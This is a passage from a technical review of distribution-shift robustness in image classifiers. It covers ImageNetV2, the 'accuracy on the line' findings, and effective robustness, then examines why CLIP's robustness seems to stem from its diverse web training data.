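Recht and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that years of tuning explained the drop on ImageNetV2. They trained a ResNet-50 five times, each time holding back a different 50,000 training images and training on the validation images instead. Top-5 accuracy on the held-back images was about 92.6% every time, close to the 92.5% on the original validation set. On ImageNetV2 it was 84.7%.

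The matching had a flaw, however. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that about ten workers per image give only a rough estimate of its selection frequency. An image that nine of them marked may be one that only 70% of people would mark in the long run. A pool of search results contains many doubtful images, and some will score well by luck. The new set can therefore be harder than the old one even though the average measured frequencies are similar (0.73 and 0.71). This weakens any claim about the true size of the drop, but it matters less for comparing networks, since they were all tested on the same images.

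### A line through all the networks

The ranking of the networks barely changed between the two test sets. Recht and colleagues found that a simple formula predicted top-1 accuracy on ImageNetV2 from accuracy on the old images:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

The formula gives 71.8% for PNASNet-5L, which scored 82.9% on the old images, and the measured figure was 72.2%. For AlexNet it gives 42.5%, and the measured figure was 44.0%. The relationship was also linear for the two easier versions of the new test set, which used images with higher selection frequencies.

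The slope is slightly above 1, so more accurate networks lose slightly less. That looks like a small robustness gain from better design, but it could also be a side effect of how percentages behave. Recht and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model, which they did not present as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty $d$, and each network has a single skill $s$. The network is right with probability $\Phi(s-d)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the network's accuracy is

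$$\alpha = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Applying the inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$, known as the probit, to both sides leaves a straight-line function of $s$. Two test sets with different difficulties are then related by

$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{old}}) + v, \qquad u=\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \quad v=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

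where 1 marks the old set and 2 the new one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both sets have a spread of 1 and the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5. A network with skill 0.2 falls from 55.6% to 41.6%, a loss of 14 points. One with skill 1.35 falls from 83.0% to 72.6%, a loss of about 10. The new images are harder by the same amount for both networks, and neither has any special talent for them. The stronger one loses less because more of its correct answers were comfortably correct to begin with.

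### Fisher vectors on the same line

Recht and colleagues also ran the old method on both test sets, so designed and learned features can be compared directly. Their best Fisher-vector classifier, built on SIFT and local colour statistics with 256 clusters, scored 35.1% on the old images and 24.1% on the new ones.

Whether hand-engineered features appear more robust than learned ones depends on the scale used. The percentage formula predicts 18.8% for the Fisher vector classifier, 5 points below the measured figure, which would make hand-engineered features appear more robust. But that formula describes convolutional networks with much higher accuracy, and a straight line in percentages fits poorly over a wide range. Recht and colleagues found that a single line on the probit scale fitted both families, from 21% to 83% accuracy. As a rough check, a probit line drawn through just AlexNet and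 PNASNet-5L predicts 25.3% for the Fisher vectors, about a point above the measured figure.

Learned features made recognition much more accurate on both sets of images, but a Fisher-vector classifier's accuracy fell by about as much as its low starting accuracy would predict. This fits poorly with the learned-features account, which suggests that networks free of SIFT's limits would also cope better with a change of images. The comparison has two weaknesses. The team wrote its own Fisher-vector program, whose top-5 accuracy was 17% lower than the published figure, and ImageNetV2 differs only mildly from the original ImageNet. It contains ordinary photographs, not the odd viewpoints or drawings on which learned features might have had more of an advantage.

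### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori and colleagues used the line to define effective robustness exactly, as something separate from general accuracy. Suppose one model falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on shifted images, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

Let $\text{acc}_1$ be accuracy on the standard test set and $\text{acc}_2$ accuracy on the shifted one. Taori and colleagues fit a baseline $\beta$ to ordinary networks, meaning ones that trained only on ImageNet with no special steps to make them robust. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its distance above that baseline:

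$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

They fit the baseline on the logit scale, which stretches the ends of the range much as the probit does:

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = a\,\text{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

This example uses the invented values $a=1$ and $b=-0.6$. A model with 75% standard accuracy has a logit of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.50, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 62.2%. If the model scores 70% on the shifted images, its effective robustness is +7.8 points. On the same line, the model that fell from 80% to 75% has an effective robustness of +6.3 points, and the one that fell from 90% to 76% has −7.2.

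Effective robustness can be high in a useless model, so Taori and colleagues added a second measure. If $f'$ is a version of $f$ that someone has altered to make it more robust, its relative robustness is

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

Suppose the original model lies on the invented line, with 80% standard and 68.7% shifted accuracy. An alteration that takes it to 75% and 70% gives it a modest relative robustness of +1.3. A harsher alteration that takes it to 65% and 60% would raise effective robustness to +9.5, but relative robustness would be −8.7. This second model is worse than the original because it makes more mistakes on both sets of images. A useful method has to score above zero on both measures.

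### 204 networks in 213 test conditions

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks, including 78 ordinary ones, 86 designed or trained to be robust, and 30 trained on much more data. The 213 test conditions included natural test sets, 38 kinds of corruption, and pixel changes computed to cause errors.

For ordinary networks, standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy very well. The line's $r^2$, the share of the variation it accounted for, was 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet, even though ObjectNet's photographs look very different from ImageNet's. The table below combines accuracy figures from Recht and colleagues with the effective robustness that Taori and colleagues measured on ImageNetV2 for the same designs.

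| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | −0.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | +0.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | +0.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | +0.3 |
| PNASNet-5L | 82.9% | 72.2% | +0.2 |

Other ordinary designs also typically stayed within about a point of the line. On ImageNet-A, networks better than a ResNet-50 gained at least 8 points for each extra point on ImageNet, but this apparent exception mostly reflects how the dataset's makers chose the images.

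Methods meant to improve robustness did little better on natural shifts. Among the non-standard networks, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and for pixel attacks it was −0.05. Corruptions were a better guide to accuracy on still frames from one video collection (0.61), but no single synthetic test predicted results on all the natural shifts. Training on one corruption mostly helped only with that corruption.

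The collection also includes the networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on paintings. The ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images had a strong shape bias and an effective robustness of +1.4 points on ImageNetV2. But its ImageNet accuracy was 16 points below a standard ResNet-50's, so it labelled far fewer of the new photographs correctly. The version trained on both kinds of image and then on ImageNet alone was almost exactly on the line.

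Adversarial training did help in one setting, on two test sets made of short runs of video frames that look nearly the same to a person. A network must label every frame in a run correctly to be scored as right. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set and 4.9 on the other. But their relative robustness was negative, at −8.5 points on the first set for versions of ResNet-50, because the training had lowered their overall accuracy so much.

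Renditions gave the most encouraging results. On ImageNet-R, DeepAugment combined with AugMix produced an effective robustness of 11.2 points. This combination heavily alters the training images but does not change the network design. A ResNet-50 trained with it had an effective robustness of −0.1 points on ImageNetV2. A network can therefore gain a good deal on one natural shift and nothing on another, a difference that a single robustness score would hide.

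### Extra data helped only sometimes

The main exceptions to the line on ordinary photographs were networks trained on more data, and even these were inconsistent. In their main discussion of ImageNetV2, Taori and colleagues report results from 0.23 points below the line to 2.1 points above it.

| Network | Extra training data | Effective robustness, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 classes of the full ImageNet database | +2.1 |
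| ResNeXt (a variant of ResNet) | 1 billion Instagram images | about +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million images held by Google | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | the same 300 million images | −0.23 |

Their full list contains a lower value, −1.35 points, for a large ResNet from Google's BiT family that also used the full ImageNet database. Networks that used this source of extra images thus had both the largest gain in the table and a clear loss. Even for the most accurate network, EfficientNet-L2, the extra data only narrowed the gap between the old and new photographs from an expected 8.6 points to 7.5.

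To test the effect of quantity alone, Taori and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, ranging from a half to one thirty-second of the images. They also trained networks on 500, 250 and 125 classes and tested them all on the same 125. Accuracy fell with less data, but the networks stayed on the line. More images of the same kind apparently raise accuracy on old and new photographs together.

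This experiment cannot show what happens with datasets larger than ImageNet, or when the extra images come from another source. It suggests that the kind of images matters more than the number. CLIP, which appeared the following year, was well above the line. However, ImageNet accuracy is a questionable baseline for models trained on other sources, and later researchers have proposed using several test sets together.

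### Where the line breaks

The line might have been a quirk of ImageNet. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, checked this with more than 3,000 models and several kinds of image. For each task they compared in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on test images from the same source as the training images, with accuracy on a shifted set. The existing theory gave them little reason to expect a line. It bounds the gap between the two accuracies by a measure of how different the two sets of images are:

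$$|\text{acc}_D(f) - \text{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D')$$

For a large shift this permits almost any result, including a network that is excellent on one set and poor on the other.

The relationship was often very tight. On the probit scale, the line explained 99.6% of the variation on ImageNetV2 across 219 models. On satellite photographs, where the shifted images came from later years and the score was for the worst-performing region of the world, it explained 98.4%. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, it explained over 99% on four other test sets with matching labels.

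The models on those lines included convolutional networks and transformers, as well as logistic regression, nearest-neighbour matching and random forests. When Miller and colleagues changed the size of the models, stopped training early, or trained on as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, the models only moved along the line.

Miller and colleagues also found cases where a model's accuracy on familiar data was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on new data. In one task, models had to spot tumours in patches of tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread persisted when the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model. Heavily altering the training images reduced the spread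 but did not remove it.

Some corruptions of CIFAR-10, particularly Gaussian noise, also produced loose relationships. On photographs from wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from random weights, and the line fit the models trained from random weights poorly. Pretraining on ImageNet made no such difference on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images. So changing the training data can move a model off the line, but does not always do so.

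Accuracy on shifted data can even fall as in-distribution accuracy rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy training data combined with features unrelated to the label can make the correlation negative, and they proved a lower bound on the shifted error of linear classifiers under such conditions. Shortcuts can have the same effect. In the wolf example, a network that learns to use snow more effectively gets more of the usual wolves right but more of the wolves on grass wrong. The close fit on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet therefore may not hold for a new shift.

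### Transformers and convolutional networks

The largest recent change in design is the transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them. Early studies mostly concluded that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, but the networks they compared differed in size, and the transformers had often trained on more images and with different training methods.

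*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) compares the two designs under a single training setup. Convolutional networks resisted pixel changes computed to fool them as well as transformers did when they used the transformers' training recipes. Transformers kept an advantage on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and stylised images, which the paper attributes to attention. Part of the ImageNet-A result is suspect, because that set consists of photographs that fooled a convolutional network.

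A year later, the transformers' advantage had shrunk further. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, compared the best transformers with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows several of their design choices but does not use attention. ConvNeXt was as robust, and sometimes more so, which suggests that attention was not the source of the transformers' robustness. Neither family was a clear winner, and both relied too heavily on texture and background.

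*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives a sense of how much network design matters compared with data. It covers images with several shifts at once, both in datasets where researchers control the shifts and in real-world datasets. The figures are percentage accuracy for networks trained from random weights and networks pretrained on ImageNet.

| Network | Controlled, random start | Controlled, pretrained | Real-world, random start | Real-world, pretrained |
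|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 60.1 | 82.6 | 52.6 | 67.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 57.0 | 80.0 | 47.0 | 67.5 |
| Vision transformer | 49.6 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 70.9 |

On the controlled datasets, pretraining added 19 to 29 points of accuracy, while the choice among pretrained networks made a difference of about 4. Design mattered more on the real-world datasets, where the pretrained transformer was 9 points ahead of the smallest ResNet. But the transformer was behind that ResNet when both started from random weights. The newer design helped only with enough data, so the gain is hard to attribute to design or data alone. These accuracies are also not corrected for how well each network does on unshifted images.

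The same caution applies to *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that applies changes such as snow or a cartoon style at gradually increasing strength. Among ResNets trained on ImageNet, larger ones lost less accuracy. This helps in choosing a network, but the skill-and-difficulty model predicts the same result for any more accurate network, robust or not.

### Progress on ImageNet and progress elsewhere

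In those tests, a trained network names familiar kinds of object in unfamiliar images. Many practical users instead retrain an ImageNet network on their own labelled pictures, and they need to know whether a better ImageNet network is a better starting point. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tried 19 designs, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt and including three transformers, on six datasets collected for specific purposes. They carefully tuned the training of each network.

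They then fitted a line to the networks with over 70% ImageNet accuracy. Every task is scored from 0 to 100, so a slope of 0.11 in the table means that scoring 10 points higher on ImageNet was associated with scoring 1.1 points higher on the task.

| Dataset | Task | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | protein patterns in cells | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | animals caught on wildlife cameras | 0.11 | 0.17 |
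| SIIM-ISIC | melanoma | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Cassava | leaf disease | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| APTOS 2019 | eye disease from diabetes | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| EuroSAT | satellite images | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The designs that came after VGG brought little or no progress on four of the six tasks. The correlations are weak throughout, so even the larger slopes are uncertain.

A flat line might only mean that the task is too easy to separate better networks from worse ones. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt checked for this using public competitions, where many teams had already pushed the scores up. The eye-disease competition measured agreement with the doctors' grades, with 1 being perfect. The winning entry, which combined several networks, scored 0.936. With larger images, more varied alterations to the training images and extra data, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890. There was room to improve,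 but the better ImageNet design did not raise the score. Altering the colours and geometry of the training images alone added about 0.03.

These results differ from earlier work, in which networks with higher ImageNet accuracy consistently did better on 12 other datasets. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt traced the images in all 12 to the web, often to the same search engines and Flickr pages as ImageNet's. ImageNet accuracy may therefore predict accuracy well on other web photographs but poorly on clinical or satellite images. Retraining on a new task also differs from facing a shift with no new labels, so the flat lines here do not contradict the steep ones that Miller and colleagues found.

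PNASNet-5L is 28 percentage points more accurate than AlexNet on ImageNetV2, so it is the better choice for classifying new photographs of everyday objects. But its effective robustness is only about half a point higher, which is within the scatter among ordinary networks. Better design reduced failures mainly by making networks more accurate on all photographs, and the gap between old and new images shrank only as much as that higher accuracy predicts.

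## The case that diverse web data made recognition more robust

Better designs moved networks along the line that links ordinary accuracy to accuracy on shifted images, but almost never off it. CLIP, which OpenAI announced in early 2021, was far above the line on all five of the usual natural test sets. But it had trained on about 300 times as many images as an ImageNet network, from a different source, with captions instead of labels and a different loss, and it classified pictures by comparing them with written class names. Researchers then had to work out which of these differences made it more robust.

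### How CLIP learns from captions

The full ImageNet database took more than 25,000 workers to label, and a network trained on the challenge images can only choose among a thousand names. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI instead used text that people had already written. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how they collected 400 million images with accompanying text by searching the web for 500,000 words and phrases and keeping up to 20,000 pairs for each. Unlike ImageNet, this collection did not rely on workers who voted on whether a picture matched a definition and were told to leave out drawings.

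CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both so that a picture and its own caption get similar lists. For a picture with list $u_i$ and a caption with list $v_j$, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{u_i\cdot v_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|v_j\|}$$

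The program takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the similarity of every picture to every caption. It then treats the batch as $2N$ small classification problems: to pick the right caption for each picture, and the right picture for each caption. The contrastive loss averages the usual classification loss over all of them:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

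The temperature $\tau$ is a learned number that sets how much small differences in similarity matter. Here is a batch of three pairs, with invented similarities and $\tau = 0.1$.

| | "Grandmother's teapot" | "Our dog at the beach" | "My new guitar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the teapot | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Photo of the dog | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Photo of the guitar | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

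Dividing the first row by 0.1 gives 3, 1 and 2, which a softmax turns into probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The teapot photo's own caption has the highest probability, and the photo's loss is $-\ln 0.67 \approx 0.41$. The guitar photo is closer to the teapot caption than to its own. Its probabilities are 0.57, 0.08 and 0.35, so its loss is 1.05, the largest in the table. The row losses average 0.64 and the column losses average 0.59, and the batch loss is the mean of the two, 0.62. Backpropagation then moves the guitar photo's embedding towards "My new guitar" and away from the teapot caption.

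The task is easy with three image-caption pairs, but OpenAI used batches of 32,768, so the model had to pick out the caption for one guitar picture from among captions for many other guitars. The team had also tried training a network to write the caption, but the contrastive loss was 4 to 10 times as efficient, measured by ImageNet accuracy for a given amount of computing.

Once trained, CLIP can classify images without any labelled examples of the classes, which researchers call zero-shot classification. For ImageNet, the program puts each of the thousand class names into a sentence, such as "a photo of a teapot", and runs the sentences through the text encoder. It then encodes the picture and returns the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to it. The encoded sentences do the same job as the weights in the last layer of an ImageNet network, but they come from words instead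 of labelled photographs.

The wording matters a little, because a bare "crane" could be a bird or a machine and web captions are rarely single words. The template above raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over bare class names, and averaging 80 different templates added another 3.5. Without labelled examples, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, compared with 11.5% for a 2016 system that learned from the text attached to 30 million Flickr photographs.

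### CLIP and a ResNet of equal accuracy

Zero-shot CLIP and a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs both score 76.2% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues could therefore compare the two models on shifted images without correcting for differences in general accuracy.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
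| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

The last row, ImageNet-A, is the least informative because of how that dataset was built. Sketches and renditions are rare in ImageNet but common on the open web. On the ordinary photographs of ImageNetV2, CLIP lost about half as much accuracy as the ResNet. The gain on ObjectNet is much larger, and only 2.3 points of CLIP's score there came from using ObjectNet's own class names instead of ImageNet's.

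The network design did not produce these gains. OpenAI trained five versions of CLIP with ResNet image encoders and three with vision transformers, and all of them were more robust than ordinary ImageNet networks of the same accuracy. Fang and colleagues also note that the image encoder's design and size did not affect CLIP's robustness. The transformers needed about a third as much computation to train to a given accuracy, which is why the best model was one of them.

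CLIP did badly on some very simple images. It reached 88% accuracy on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, while people reach 99.75%. Even a linear classifier on raw pixels did better than CLIP. When Radford and colleagues searched the 400 million training images, they found almost none that resembled MNIST digits. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that announced the model, gives this as an example of poor generalisation to images that the training data did not cover. A model with a generally more robust way of seeing should have done well on digits, so this is early evidence that CLIP's advantage came from its data.

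### Five possible causes

Fang and colleagues listed five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the written prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss. They then tried to vary them one at a time.

The number of training images is the easiest explanation to set aside, since Taori and colleagues had already found that training on random subsets of ImageNet left effective robustness unchanged. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) found the same at web scale in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*. They compared CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. All three groups of models followed the same trend when the test images varied in pose, size, colour and similar factors.

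To test the effect of language, Fang and colleagues needed one set of images with both labels and real captions. ImageNet's images come largely from Flickr, where most photographs have a title, a description or tags, and an early release of the database listed each image's web address. They started with 14,197,122 addresses and kept those from Flickr that belonged to the challenge classes, which left 642,147 images. After removing images that were not in the challenge training set and text that contained profanity, they had 463,622 photographs with text written by their owners. That text included the class name for 94% of the photographs.

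They trained a ResNet-50 on these photographs twice, once with the captions as the image encoder of a CLIP model and once with the labels as an ordinary classifier. They also trained both kinds of model on smaller random samples, which allows comparison of models with similar ImageNet accuracy. The table shows some of their results as percentages.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
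|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions, all the images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 40% of the images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels, all the images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

The caption model needed all the images to reach an accuracy that the classifier reached with about a third of them. Interpolating between the two classifiers on either side of it in accuracy gives expected scores of about 25% on ImageNetV2, 12% on ImageNet-R, 4% on ImageNet-Sketch and 7% on ObjectNet. The caption model scored a point or so lower on the first three and about two points higher on ObjectNet. Fang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model follow roughly the same trend and that neither comes close to OpenAI's CLIP.

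Because 463,622 captions may be too few to learn a language from, the researchers also replaced the text encoder with the one OpenAI had trained on 400 million image-text pairs, keeping its weights fixed. They still trained the image encoder on ImageNet photographs. ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve.

They also replaced the captions with a template containing only the class name, which raised accuracy to 50.5%, slightly above the classifier's 48.7%. The extra words in the owners' captions seem to have made learning harder. For example, one photograph of a rocking chair was titled "Silent Rocker" and had a description about somebody's mother leaving the building.

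The next experiment used YFCC-15M, a collection of 14.8 million Flickr photographs with English titles or descriptions, but removed most of the language. A CLIP model trained on this collection has higher effective robustness than an ImageNet network, though its accuracy is much lower than that of OpenAI's CLIP. Fang and colleagues tried to match the YFCC-trained model without a text encoder.

Fang and colleagues began with a network that other researchers had trained on the YFCC photographs alone, using a method called SimCLR. SimCLR crops and recolours each photograph in two ways and trains the network to recognise which two versions came from the same original, so it needs no labels or captions. Fang and colleagues then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes. If a caption contained exactly one, they used that class as the photograph's label, so a picture of a ruined abbey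 with "church" in its caption was labelled as a church. The search labelled 1,694,125 photographs, 11.4% of the collection, in 953 of the thousand classes, and they trained the network briefly on these labels.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all the captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then matched labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models have similar effective robustness. Fang and colleagues trained classifiers on the captioned ImageNet photographs, and interpolating between them gives an average of about 15% on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet for a network with 37.9% accuracy. Against this baseline, changing the photographs gained 4 points or more, though the comparison is rough because those classifiers were ResNets and the YFCC models were vision transformers.

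Most of the accuracy came from pretraining on images without labels. The same network reached only 5.7% on ImageNet when trained on the matched labels from a random start. Starting from the SimCLR weights raised this to 32.1%, provided that training sampled all classes equally, since one class had 280,351 photographs and another had one. Searching for synonyms and augmenting the images more heavily raised it to 35.7%. Training for longer lowered accuracy, probably because the network began to memorise wrong labels.

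The experiment still relied on language, because its labels came from captions. But it shows that a model can be as robust as a small CLIP model without a text encoder or the full wording of the captions. Fang and colleagues argue that captions affect robustness indirectly, by making it easy to train on varied photographs that nobody has labelled.

Most of ImageNet's photographs also came from Flickr, so the difference between ImageNet and YFCC-15M probably lies in how the photographs were selected. ImageNet's were found by searching for each class and then filtered by workers' votes, whereas YFCC-15M kept any photograph with English text.

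Fang and colleagues tested whether CLIP's text prompts were the source of its robustness. This was possible because a description such as "a photo of a teapot" is not tied to any training image. They ran over a hundred tests on a trained CLIP model, using OpenAI's templates, bare class names, or class names surrounded by random words, and varying the number of templates from 1 to 80. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate.

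An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model scores 75% on ImageNet and 62.2% on shifted images, exactly matching the line used earlier to illustrate effective robustness. Replacing 40% of its answers with random guesses lowers these scores to about 45% and 37%. The line predicts only 31% on shifted images for a model with 45% accuracy on ImageNet, so the altered model has an effective robustness of about +6 points. Random guesses are equally bad on every test set, so mixing them in reduces the difference between the two scores. Fang and colleagues found that changing the prompts had much the same effect as mixing in random guesses.

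Several methods train a network on images alone with a contrastive loss or something close to it. Fang and colleagues tested three of them, SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, all pretrained on ImageNet, and found little or no effective robustness. MAE, which hides most of an image and trains the network to fill in the hidden parts, did somewhat better, for reasons they could not explain, but was still much less robust than CLIP.

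These tests show that neither a contrastive loss nor captions help much on ImageNet's photographs. Either might still help when the images are varied, and the tests on YFCC cover only models with under 40% accuracy on ImageNet.

### What captions and the loss may add

Xue and colleagues prove in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (2023) that, in a simplified setting, robustness depends on the loss function and the richness of the captions as well as the diversity of the images.

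In the wolf example, the argument is that an ordinary classifier can rely largely on snow because every wolf has the same label. The contrastive loss also requires the model to tell wolf photographs apart, because each has its own caption. If one caption mentions a howling wolf and another a wolf with pups, the model cannot use snow to distinguish them and has to learn features that vary among wolves. Captions about snowy streets and ski slopes can also help by teaching the model that snow is a thing with its own name, which makes it less likely to treat snow as part of a wolf.

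This mechanism depends on captions that describe what is in the picture, and a title like "Silent Rocker" does not. This could reconcile the proof with Fang and colleagues' finding that captions made no difference on ImageNet's photographs. A study by Santurkar and colleagues (2022) is consistent with this explanation. It compared how well features from CLIP and from image-only training worked for new tasks, and found that captions helped if the dataset was large enough and the captions were descriptive and consistent.

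Another experiment found that the loss matters in the opposite direction. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, thought that Fang and colleagues had compared models too weak to support conclusions about strong ones. They therefore reduced the task to 100 ImageNet classes, which a network can learn to classify accurately from far fewer images. Their training collection, JANuS, combines captioned ImageNet photographs with pictures of the same classes from OpenImages, LAION and YFCC. They expanded the ImageNet portion with over 50,000 photographs that they labelled themselves. Every image has both a label and a caption.

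They trained more than 25 models on different amounts of this data, some with captions and the contrastive loss, and others with labels and the ordinary classification loss. With small training sets, the two kinds of model were about equally accurate. When the training set was at least four times larger, the models trained with labels were more robust. On these 100 classes, a ResNet-50 trained with labels on 2.4 million of the images was about as accurate and as robust as OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million.

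CLIP trained on about 167 times as many images, but that ratio overstates how inefficient captions are. All 2.4 million images in the smaller set were chosen because they seemed to show one of the 100 classes, while most of CLIP's 400 million showed something else. CLIP can also recognise things outside those classes. The result does show that a model trained with a classification loss can be robust when its training images come from several sources. Feuer and colleagues also compared over 650 published models, and there the difference between the two kinds of training was less clear. Caption-trained models did better on some sets of classes when they had very large amounts of training data.

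Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, studied a different kind of robustness, which concerns classes that are rare in the training data. Web collections contain far more pictures of some objects than others, and an ordinary classifier tends to favour the common ones. CLIP does this much less, and more descriptive captions reduced the tendency further. Part of the reason was the loss. A batch of 1,024 pairs includes only about 600 of ImageNet's thousand classes, so a picture of a rare class often competes with few of the common ones. When Wen and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier against a random subset of the classes at each step, it became about as balanced as a CLIP model trained on templates. Researchers can therefore reproduce the loss's effect without captions, and this effect does not bear directly on sketches or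 odd viewpoints.

The evidence that diverse images improve robustness is stronger than the evidence that captions do. Adding captions to a fixed set of images raises or lowers robustness by a point or two, while changing the images has a larger effect, whichever loss researchers use. None of these experiments compared training on a large, varied collection of images with rich captions to training on the same images with accurate labels, because no one has accurate labels for hundreds of millions of web images.

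### More sources are not always better

If variety explains CLIP's robustness, combining images from several sources should increase it further. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity*. They trained CLIP models on six public collections, including YFCC, LAION, and Conceptual Captions, a set of web images with cleaned-up captions. The models' robustness varied a great deal with the source, and no source was best on every test set.

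A model trained on a mixture of sources was usually less robust than one trained on the best single source, as if the weaker source had diluted the stronger one. The researchers derived the same result mathematically for a simple case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained on one collection is 10 points above the line on sketches and a model trained on another is 2 points above it. A model trained on equal parts of both would be between 2 and 10 points above the line, even if it were trained on twice as many images.

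Tu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They compared CLIP models trained on LAION with models trained on OpenAI's own collection. The LAION models were better at handling objects of unusual shape, while the OpenAI models were better at handling unusual backgrounds and poses.

"Diverse data" is therefore too loose a description of what helped. A mixture of six collections is more varied than any one of them, yet a model trained on the mixture can be less robust on a particular test than a model trained on a single collection. Robustness seems to depend on how well the training images cover the kind of picture in the test, which is also why some researchers suspect that web-trained models did well because their training data already included similar images.

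### Texture and corrupted images

Web-trained models also rely less on texture than ImageNet networks do. Tu and colleagues tested CLIP models on the images that combine one object's outline with another's surface, and found that the models tended to classify by outline. This agrees with Burgert and colleagues' cue-removal test, in which a CLIP model came closest to people. The two tests have different weaknesses, so their agreement somewhat strengthens the evidence.

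Tu and colleagues also examined which conditions caused mistakes. They used ImageNet-X, a version of ImageNet's validation set in which annotators marked how each object differs from a typical example of its class, such as in pose, colour or size. They compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 others and asked whether each did better on the marked images than its overall accuracy predicted.

| Result for zero-shot CLIP models | Conditions |
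|---|---|
| More robust than the other models | small objects, large objects, colour, shape, texture, unusual subtypes |
| About the same | background |
| Less robust | pose, partly visible objects |

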